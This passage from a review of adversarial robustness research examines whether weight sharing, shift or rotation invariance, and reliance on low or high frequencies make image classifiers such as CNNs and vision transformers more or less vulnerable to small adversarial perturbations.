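Singla and colleagues compared networks that differ in shift invariance. They measured invariance by consistency, the percentage of images that keep their predicted label after a random shift, and attacked the networks with PGD under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits. In every comparison, the less invariant networks retained accuracy better under strong attacks. They published the robust accuracies only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

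| Dataset | Less invariant (consistency) | More invariant (consistency) | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected (16% to 21%) | One convolutional layer and a global average (100%) | Locality, number of weights |
| SVHN | Fully connected | ResNets | ResNets are much deeper and more accurate on clean images |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (35%), sparse fully connected (29%) | ResNets (over 75%) | ResNets are more accurate and of a different design |
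| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Other convolutional networks (over 85%) | Depth and design |
| ImageNet | Vision transformers (78% and 84%) | ResNets (87% and 88%) | Self-attention, patches |

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comparisons are the best of these because the networks had similar accuracy without an attack. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the invariant networks started with higher accuracy and lost it faster. The ImageNet rows are the weakest evidence for an effect of invariance because the networks differ in other ways. AlexNet is an older design that ends in fully connected layers instead of a global average, and transformers differ from ResNets in far more than consistency. Singla and colleagues also checked whether batch normalisation could explain the fragility, and found that AlexNet was more robust even than VGG networks without batch normalisation.

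An experiment by Singla and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They trained networks on MNIST with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image, and varied only the amount of wrap-around padding. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Adding padding lets each filter apply at more positions, and the network averages the results.

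| Padding in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18% | 18% | 15% | 22% | 30% | 38% | 71% | 98% |

The more invariant networks were less robust. The kernel size and the number of weights stayed the same throughout, so neither locality nor capacity can explain this. But weight sharing and averaging increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which one reduced robustness. Testing a network with the same shared filters but a separate output weight for each position would help separate their effects.

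Networks can also become more invariant through their training images. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. They kept each architecture fixed and shifted the training images by larger and larger random amounts. The networks became more tolerant of shifts and less robust to PGD. The weights were shared to the same extent throughout, so sharing isn't necessary for the effect. The result fits Singla and colleagues' view that training an invariant network resembles training a fully connected one on every shifted copy of the data.

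They also looked for a way to make networks robust to shifts or rotations as well as to adversarial perturbations. Training on one and then the other failed because the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first. Combining the two and gradually making both harder gave a better balance.

### When invariance does no harm

Singla and colleagues suspected that shifted copies do harm when they spread the data over more dimensions. They tested this with artificial signals of 2,000 values. In one dataset, each class consisted of $n$ random vectors at right angles to one another. The shifts of even one such vector fill all 2,000 dimensions. In the other, each class consisted of sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions. The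 table gives the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation needed to change the answer:

| Data | Network | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors | Shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The invariant network's decision boundary was 2.5 to 3.5 times closer than the fully connected network's on the random vectors, but two to three times farther away on the waves. So invariance can increase robustness when it matches the structure of the data.

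The waves also show a limit of the linear theorem. They all average zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate them. The convolutional network separated them with a wide margin because its nonlinear units can detect a wave's frequency regardless of its position.

Singla and colleagues used a third dataset to separate the effect of dimension from that of margin. They gave all vectors in a class a common component of strength $p$, which guarantees a linear margin of at least $\sqrt2\,p$ however many vectors there are. They trained only fully connected networks on it. Raising $n$ from 50 to 200 reduced the average distance from 0.106 to 0.060 with $p=0$, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with $p=0.3$. The margin therefore predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did. Singla and colleagues describe these experiments as a tentative start and didn't repeat them on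 photographs.

How a network becomes invariant may matter too. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, point out that common pooling operations, such as taking the maximum, discard part of the signal's structure along with its position. In an extreme case, averaging over raw pixels can't distinguish any two images with the same total brightness. They replaced the pooling step with the triple correlation, which compares a feature map with two shifted or rotated copies of itself and keeps everything except the shift or rotation. Their networks resisted attacks that search for a different image with the same output. This suggests that some of the harm comes from lossy pooling, which a network can avoid without giving up invariance, although the attacks didn't test small perturbations.

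### The lowest frequency and the highest

At first sight, these results contradict Caro and colleagues' finding that shared weights move perturbations towards high frequencies. In the two-dot example, the harmful direction changes all pixels equally, so it has zero frequency, the lowest there is.

Singla and colleagues' networks end with a global average, which makes them shift-invariant. The small networks in Caro and colleagues' main comparison end with a dense output layer, so they are equivariant only up to that layer, and the theorem about mean brightness doesn't apply to them.

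A dense output layer doesn't guarantee a wide margin either. With three layers and full-width kernels, the linear networks of Gunasekar and colleagues can represent the widest-margin solution for the two dots in a row of $N$ pixels, which is a spike at the dot. But training favours a small $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/3}$. When scaled to give the dots scores of 1 and −1, the spike has a norm of $N$, while the constant vector and a vector that alternates between 1 and −1 each have a norm of only $\sqrt N$. Both of these vectors place the boundary at a distance of $1/\sqrt N$ from the dots, the constant one using only the lowest frequency and the alternating one only the highest. The bias toward few frequencies can therefore reduce the $\ell_2$ margin as much as invariance does, though with three layers training needn't reach the smallest norm.

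Nonlinear networks with a global average can respond to frequencies above the lowest. Suppose a layer subtracts each pixel from its left neighbour, applies ReLU and averages the results. It gives 0 for a constant row and 1 for a row that alternates between 1 and −1, wherever the pattern starts, so the network is shift-invariant and still sensitive to the finest stripes. Caro and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 are consistent with this, since the network ends in a global average and its adversarial perturbations still moved to higher frequencies during training. Singla and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in their image experiments, but not the spectra of the perturbations, so it remains unclear how much mean brightness contributes to the weakness of networks trained on photographs.

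### Networks with random weights

Another approach is to study networks before training. Earlier work had shown that, for fully connected networks with random weights, some perturbation of length about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt N$ usually changes the sign of the output, where $N$ is the number of input values. This length is the typical size of a single input value. It is also about as short as a sign-changing perturbation can be, because changing the sign of even a random linear function requires a perturbation of that order.

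Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial perturbations too. The proof applies the same rotation to the channel values at every position. As in Li and colleagues' argument about fully connected networks, this doesn't change the distribution of the network's outputs, because the first-layer weights are random. If the output is positive for a substantial fraction of the rotated inputs and negative for a substantial fraction, then in high dimensions nearly every input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

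The guaranteed distance depends on the number of channels rather than the total size of the input. With 64 channels at each of 1,024 positions, the input size $N$ is 65,536. Up to constant factors, Daniely's result guarantees an adversarial perturbation at a relative distance of 1/8 for any input and 1/64 for a typical one, compared with 1/256 for fully connected networks. The result covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth and almost any width, but it gives no method for finding the perturbation.

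Daniely and Mehalel (2026) closed this gap in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output. If most input values aren't close to zero, the relative distance is of order $1/\sqrt N$, as it is for fully connected networks.

Their argument combines three facts about a random network. Its output is at most some constant $a$ in size. The gradient with respect to the input has a length of at least some constant $C$. And within a distance of $2a/C$ from the input, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. Following the gradient downhill over that distance lowers a positive output by at least

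$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a,$$

which makes it negative. The constants don't grow with the image, whereas the length of the image does, so the perturbation becomes relatively smaller. To control the gradient, Daniely and Mehalel use the property of shared layers that Tsuzuku and Sato also relied on: each frequency has its own small matrix. They show that none of these matrices is likely to amplify its input by more than a constant factor.

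The theorem requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen much and smooth activation functions. This excludes plain ReLU, which isn't smooth, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. The number of channels must also grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. This applies even to the input, although a colour photograph has only three channels.

So before training, weight sharing changes a network's vulnerability by at most a constant factor. This result for random weights doesn't show how training changes the distance to the boundary. In the two-dot task, training moved the fully connected network's boundary out to a distance of 1, while the shift-invariant network's stayed at $1/\sqrt d$. The 2026 theorem assumes a dense output layer with random weights, so it doesn't cover the shift-invariant network, which uses a global average instead. A random network's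 answers have no correct label, so an adversarial perturbation here is any small change to the input that flips the output.

### Sharing weights across rotations

Some networks share weights across orientations as well as positions. A typical rotation-equivariant layer applies each filter rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If sharing or invariance generally reduced robustness, these networks should be less robust than ordinary convolutional ones.

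Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo examined three rotation-equivariant designs in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that rotation-equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. This is expected, because such attacks use changes like rotation, which these networks are designed to handle. The finding doesn't show how the networks respond to small changes in pixel values.

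Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a trade-off between tolerance of rotation and robustness to pixel perturbations. They trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks on randomly rotated images, gradually widening the range of angles. As the range widened, both kinds of network became more tolerant of rotation but less robust to PGD. When an ordinary convolutional network was trained on MNIST with all angles, its robustness fell by more than 50% at a perturbation limit of 0.1 per pixel. With angles up to 60 degrees, robustness stayed above 80% even at a limit of 0.3. That is suspiciously high for a network without adversarial training, so the attack may have missed many perturbations. Stronger adversarial training also made networks less tolerant of rotation.

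This experiment varies the training images rather than the extent of sharing, and the trend was similar in both architectures, so it is evidence about learned invariance. The theorem in Kamath and colleagues' 2021 paper also applies to any classifier, with or without shared weights. In its artificial task, one input value matches the label with probability $p$, and many others each carry a weak clue that an attacker can reverse. With $p=0.6$, a classifier that is right on 97% of randomly shifted inputs can be right on at most 35% of attacked ones. A classifier that used only the first value would be right on 60% of both. The trade-off comes from the data, because high accuracy requires the clues that an attacker can reverse.

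Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They added rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant filters to convolutional networks, trained them without adversarial examples, and attacked them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their best design, which had parallel ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant branches, was more robust than the ordinary network. A ten-layer network with equivariant filters throughout reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with perturbations limited to 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

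Their other results are less favourable. In the ten-layer networks, two of the four mixed designs had almost no accuracy left under PGD at higher limits. They also attacked networks on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Mean accuracy over 19 kinds of corruption was:

| Network | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 7.3% | 1.3% |
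| Ordinary and rotation branches | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary, rotation and scale branches | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| The same three, with learned weighting | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| Rotation layer followed by ordinary layers | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Only one equivariant design was more robust than the ordinary network, and the three-branch design that was most accurate on clean CIFAR-10 was less robust. If sharing weights across rotations improved robustness by itself, the results should depend less on how the branches are combined.

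The theory in that paper doesn't settle the matter either. Wang, Uddin and colleagues prove that the gradient has the same length for an image and all its rotated versions. A rotation-equivariant network is therefore equally robust on all of them, but that robustness could be low. Kamath and colleagues had similarly observed that if a network is fully invariant, an attack that works on one image works on its rotated copy once the perturbation is rotated too.

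*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the two-dot example. It studies a rotation-equivariant quantum classifier that can use the average brightness of each ring of pixels around the centre. Rotation leaves these averages unchanged, just as shifts leave mean brightness unchanged. Removing them from the model made it more robust to perturbations designed against other networks, and reduced accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training did. It improved robustness more than adversarial training when the perturbations came from a convolutional network or a ResNet-18, but less when they came from simpler models. Attacks on the model itself would be a harder test, because an attacker could target whatever features remain.

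## Does a lower-frequency perturbation mean a more robust network?

On photographs, Caro and colleagues' networks without weight sharing had lower-frequency perturbations than their convolutional ones. This doesn't show that the networks without weight sharing are harder to fool, because a network could be just as easy to fool with broad stripes as with fine ones.

### Attack success and perturbation size

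In their preprint, Caro and colleagues tested PGD against 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, allowing it to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack succeeded on 100% of images for 16 of the networks, including the convolutional, fully connected and locally connected ones. It succeeded on 99.7% for the ordinary vision transformer with 4-pixel patches and 99.9% for the transformer with 8-pixel patches and an unshared first layer.

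We can't rank the networks by these figures because the limit on the perturbation is too high. Suppose an attack typically needs a change of 1/255 to fool one network and 4/255 to fool another. The second network is far more robust, but with a limit of 8/255 the attack would succeed against both nearly every time. The preprint gives no success rates for smaller limits.

In the abstract of a revised preprint, Caro and colleagues write that using larger kernels or avoiding convolution reduces the high-frequency bias, "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The 2024 abstract keeps the claim about frequency but drops the quoted clause. The main text of the journal version contains no new measurement of robustness that would explain the omission. However, the attack success rates don't establish the dropped claim, since they would be the same if susceptibility had fallen by half.

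The preprint also gives the average size of the perturbations, measured as the $\ell_2$ norm of their Fourier coefficients. Among the ReLU networks, it was 24.6 for the one with local kernels and shared weights, 22.3 for the locally connected one, 22.1 for the fully connected one and 20.6 for the one with full kernels. Taken at face value, these averages imply that the attacker needed a perturbation about 9% smaller when local kernels didn't share weights, which would make the locally connected network slightly less robust.

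But these sizes probably don't measure the distance to the decision boundary. Caro and colleagues don't say which attack produced them, though they use PGD with a pixel limit for most of their results. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within that limit but doesn't minimize the $\ell_2$ length. Against a linear network with two classes, the strongest perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by exactly 8/255, so its length is 1.74 whether the boundary is 0.1 or 1 away. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which they also ran, searches for a small perturbation and would have been more informative. They show spectra for this attack but don't identify any lengths as coming from it.

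The preprint does report one link between the frequency and size of perturbations. As the perturbations against the ResNet-18 moved to higher frequencies during training, they became smaller. They grew again after about 20 epochs, when a learning rate reset made the network less accurate. Accuracy, frequency and size all changed together in this run, so it can't show that frequency affects size.

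### Why the two might be related

There is a reasonable argument that low-frequency networks should be more robust on photographs. For a linear classifier with its threshold at zero, the $\ell_2$ distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is

$$\text{distance}=\frac{|\beta\cdot x|}{\lVert\beta\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose the two classes are $x$ and $-x$, where $x$ contains a slow wave of strength 10 and a fast wave of strength 1. The decision boundary is 10 away from each image if the classifier uses only the slow wave, and 1 away if it uses only the fast wave. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so an attacker may need a larger perturbation to fool a network that relies on those frequencies.

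The numerator, however, depends on how far apart the classes are along the pattern, and the pattern's frequency doesn't enter the formula. If the slow wave had strength 1 and the fast wave 10, a network that relied on the fast one would be more robust. Much of the low-frequency energy in photographs comes from things like lighting, which vary within a class and don't help separate one class from another. In Singla and colleagues' two-dot example, the classifier that used the lowest frequency of all had a boundary very close to the images.

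### The frequencies a robust network needs

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and, on CIFAR-10, moves their perturbations towards low frequencies. In *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) asked which frequencies an adversarially trained network needs to classify ordinary images. They used greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes, 4,710 for training and 1,934 for validation. They trained VGG11, a small member of the VGG family of convolutional networks, once on ordinary images and once adversarially with PGD.

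They then froze each network and placed a mask $M$ in front of it, which multiplies every Fourier coefficient of the image by a learned number. With $\bar x$ for the masked version of image $x$ and $y$ for its label, the mask minimises

$$\sum_x\big[L(\bar x,y)-L(x,y)\big]^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises any change in the network's loss. The second pushes the mask's values towards zero, so the mask should keep only the frequencies the network needs.

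The masks barely affected accuracy, which fell from 89.6% to 89.2% for the ordinary network and from 79.6% to 79.0% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's mask had more of its energy at low frequencies, and the shift was stronger in some directions than in others. Adversarial training therefore seems to produce networks that depend more on low frequencies.

This doesn't show whether low frequencies cause the robustness. Training on randomly resized images also moved the mask towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images moved it towards high ones. If relying on low frequencies were enough to make a network robust, the one trained on resized images should also resist attacks, but Karantzas and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't report how accurate the adversarially trained network was under attack.

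They also used the ordinary network to learn separate masks for individual images. These masks kept very few frequencies. The filtered images looked like textures, and a person could not recognise the objects in them, but the network still classified them all correctly. They then attacked each image and filtered the result with the mask learned for the clean original. This restored the correct label for 58.8% of the images, so the attacks did much of their damage at frequencies that the network hadn't needed to classify those images. The method is not a practical defence, because computing the mask requires the clean image and its label.

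### Too much reliance on low frequencies

Some researchers see adversarially trained networks' reliance on low frequencies as a weakness. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) gave networks a growing share of each image's frequencies, starting with the lowest. The adversarially trained network's accuracy soon levelled off as they added higher frequencies. They argue that such networks ignore fine detail that could help them, even under attack.

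Their remedy is a module after the first convolutional layer. The module uses a high-pass filter to split the features into a high-frequency and a low-frequency part, processes the high-frequency part with a small three-layer convolutional network, and adds the two parts back together. An extra term in the loss keeps the weight on high frequencies close to a chosen fraction of the weight on low ones. They added the module to plain adversarial training and to three variants, TRADES, MART and AWP. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, without and with the module. They used a Wide ResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

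| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.69 → 53.76 | 27.86 → 30.27 | 54.69 → 57.55 |
| TRADES | 53.40 → 53.86 | 25.94 → 30.59 | not given |
| MART | 51.10 → 53.92 | 28.57 → 30.98 | 56.18 → 59.56 |
| AWP | 53.90 → 54.64 | 28.86 → 31.54 | 57.05 → 60.67 |

Robust accuracy rose in all eleven comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.7 points. We would expect it to have fallen if less reliance on high frequencies always meant more robustness.

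The extra layers may account for some of the improvement. In a separate test on a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.10% without the module, 47.83% with it, and 48.33% with the additional loss term. The loss term, which directly encourages the use of high frequencies, therefore added only half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs, and a difference that small could be chance.

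The same series of tests included one network trained using only the module's high-frequency features and another trained using only its low-frequency features. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were 46.27% and 46.13%. The module separates the two kinds of feature only roughly, but on this evidence neither kind is much more robust than the other.

### Networks guided by brain recordings

A more direct test is to change which frequencies a network relies on and see whether its robustness changes too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, after studying networks made robust in another way. These were ResNet-18s trained to classify 50 ImageNet categories while keeping the responses of their second-to-last layer similar to recordings of human brain activity. Seven networks each used recordings from a different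 region of the visual cortex, and those guided by later regions were more robust than the one guided by V1, the first region. Four control networks were trained with no guidance, random signals, or recordings of responses to other images.

Shao, Ren and colleagues attacked all eleven networks with PGD at 4/255 and calculated how much of each perturbation's energy lay in each frequency band. They compared this with robustness, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack limits from 1/255 to 7/255. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the highest frequency was 112 cycles. For the bands with significant results, the rank correlations across networks were:

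| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation between share of energy and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 is very suggestive because earlier research had found that people rely on the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. But the correlation comes from about ten networks, and brain guidance may have changed much else in them.

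To test for a causal effect, they trained new ResNet-18s from scratch without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band intact and randomised the phases at other frequencies. This keeps the strength of each stripe pattern but moves its light and dark stripes to random places, so only the chosen band still contains useful structure. They trained five networks for each condition:

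| Band left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles | Lower, and lower still with 50% of images |
| Below 3.5 cycles | About the same or slightly higher |
| Wider low-frequency ranges | About the same or slightly higher |
| One of the first two bands, chosen at random for each image | Lower |

Each network's perturbation spectrum moved towards the intended band. Training that favoured the band with the almost perfect correlation did harm. The spectra of the low-frequency networks shifted much further than those of the brain-guided networks, but the low-frequency networks gained much less robustness.

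The gains in robustness may be close to zero. Shao, Ren and colleagues report them only in charts. They call the gains modest in their results section, but in their methods section they describe all the frequency-biased networks as comparable to the ordinary one or less robust. When they instead filtered the training images, as earlier studies had done, even the low-frequency versions gained no robustness.

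Low frequencies do seem to matter somewhat for robustness. Randomising only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles during training reduced robustness more than randomising only the band from 28 to 56 cycles. A network may need low frequencies to be robust, but relying on them more may not be enough to make it robust. The brain-guided networks probably learned something else from the recordings, and the change in frequency accompanied it.

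This is the best evidence against a simple link between frequency and robustness, but it concerns training images, whereas removing weight sharing changes the architecture. Shao, Ren and colleagues accept that a restriction built into the network could have a different effect. They mention earlier work in which a fixed low-pass layer at the front of a network improved robustness. Such a layer also changes the gradients the attacker uses, so the improvement may partly reflect a weaker attack.

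### Early claims about transformers

Low-frequency perturbations might also indicate greater robustness in vision transformers. Caro and colleagues measured lower frequencies in perturbations against transformers than in those against convolutional networks, and Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies accounted for most of the perturbations' effect on transformers.

A different group (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared publicly available ImageNet networks on 1,000 test images in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. None of the networks had adversarial training. The third column of the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. For the last two columns, the group computed PGD perturbations at a limit of 0.01 and kept only the low or only the high frequencies of each. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that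 borrows design features from transformers.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 77.6 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| Transformer, medium | 75.7 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| Medium transformer on ResNet features | 84.0 | 27.7 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 73.8 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.7 | 15.9 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
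| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6 | 13.2 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The plain transformers were clearly more robust at this tiny limit, and they resisted the high-frequency part of the perturbations far better. Feeding a transformer ResNet features instead of raw patches removed most of that resistance. The last two columns aren't comparable with each other, because the low-frequency filter kept only 2% of the frequencies and the high-frequency filter kept 73%.

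Shao and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust because they learn fewer high-frequency features. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) offers the same explanation, based on tests with filtered photographs. Convolutional networks and MLP-Mixers lost accuracy faster when the filter removed high frequencies, while transformers lost it faster when the filter removed low ones.

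The Mixer does not fit this explanation well. In the table, it is almost as vulnerable to high frequencies as ConvNeXt, but it keeps more than twice as much accuracy under AutoAttack. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, is also hard to explain, because it reached only 7.9% under AutoAttack, less than the ResNet-50 variant. It had 40.0% under PGD at the same limit, which shows that PGD alone can make a network look much more robust than it is.

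Shao and colleagues also tested guaranteed robustness. They denoised and classified many noisy copies of each image, then took the most common answer. A clear enough majority guarantees that no perturbation below a certain $\ell_2$ length can change that answer. At a length of 0.1, the small transformer had a guaranteed accuracy of 59.4%, ConvNeXt 51.6% and a ResNet-50 45.8%. Some of this difference comes from the networks' accuracy on noisy images, which even with the denoiser was about 65% for the transformer and about 48% for the ResNet-50. The guarantee applies to the whole voting procedure, not to the network alone.

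All these comparisons confound architecture with training. Shao and colleagues deliberately used networks that their designers had tuned separately, arguing that any single training recipe would favour some of them. The plain transformers were pretrained on 14 million additional images before their ImageNet training, while the ResNet-50 variant in the table was not. Extra images alone don't seem to explain the gap, since convolutional networks with even more additional data were no more robust. But the networks also differed in augmentation and optimiser.

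### Comparisons with matched training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two networks of similar size, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and a transformer called DeiT-S with about 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs without additional data, and accuracy was almost the same, at 76.9% and 76.8%. With perturbations limited to 0.001, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 17.8% for the ResNet-50 and 22.1% for the transformer. At the more usual limit of 4/255, it reduced both to zero.

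The transformer's lead of about 4 points is far smaller than the gaps in Shao and colleagues' table. Training can evidently make a large difference even when the architecture hardly changes. At the same limit, Shao and colleagues measured 43.1% accuracy for a public version of DeiT-S trained partly on another network's predictions, nearly twice the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' version.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255. They also tried the ResNet-50 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that transformers normally use:

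| Network | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

With ReLU, the convolutional network was 9 points behind the transformer under AutoAttack. Changing its activation function closed the gap. So the transformer's advantage came from its activation function, which is unrelated to attention or to how the network handles frequencies across the image.

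The two networks were similar in size and training length but used different optimisers and augmentation, because each did badly with the other's. The ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, and the transformer lost 8.4 points under PGD when trained with the ResNet's recipe. Comparing each architecture under a recipe that suits it is probably the fairest option available.

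Bai and colleagues didn't measure spectra, so their comparison doesn't show whether the two adversarially trained networks still differed in frequency. If the networks did differ, the difference didn't make the transformer more robust. The comparison also dates from 2021, and a tie between these two networks doesn't show which kind of network is more robust in 2026.

### A fair test of weight sharing

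None of these studies compares the robustness of networks with and without weight sharing at limits where the two could differ. Singla and colleagues' padding experiment comes closest, but it changed both weight sharing and averaging at the same time.

A good first test would use Caro and colleagues' transformers with 4-pixel patches, because they were almost equally accurate with and without a shared first layer. One could train several copies of each version and attack them with perturbation limits from 0.25/255 to 8/255, so that accuracy falls gradually. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation would also give each image's distance to the decision boundary. Measuring spectra and distances on the same networks would show whether the two change together. The small convolutional and locally connected networks would provide a stronger test, since weight sharing affects every hidden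 layer in them, but they would first have to be matched in accuracy.

Each pair would also need adversarial training, because ordinary networks have almost no robustness at the perturbation limits people usually care about. Adversarial training might remove the difference in spectrum by pushing both networks towards low frequencies. It could also put the unshared network at a disadvantage unrelated to frequency, because learning a separate filter at each position already takes more examples than learning a shared one, and learning to resist attacks may well increase that need. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of training data would help to separate the effect of too few examples from the effect of frequency.
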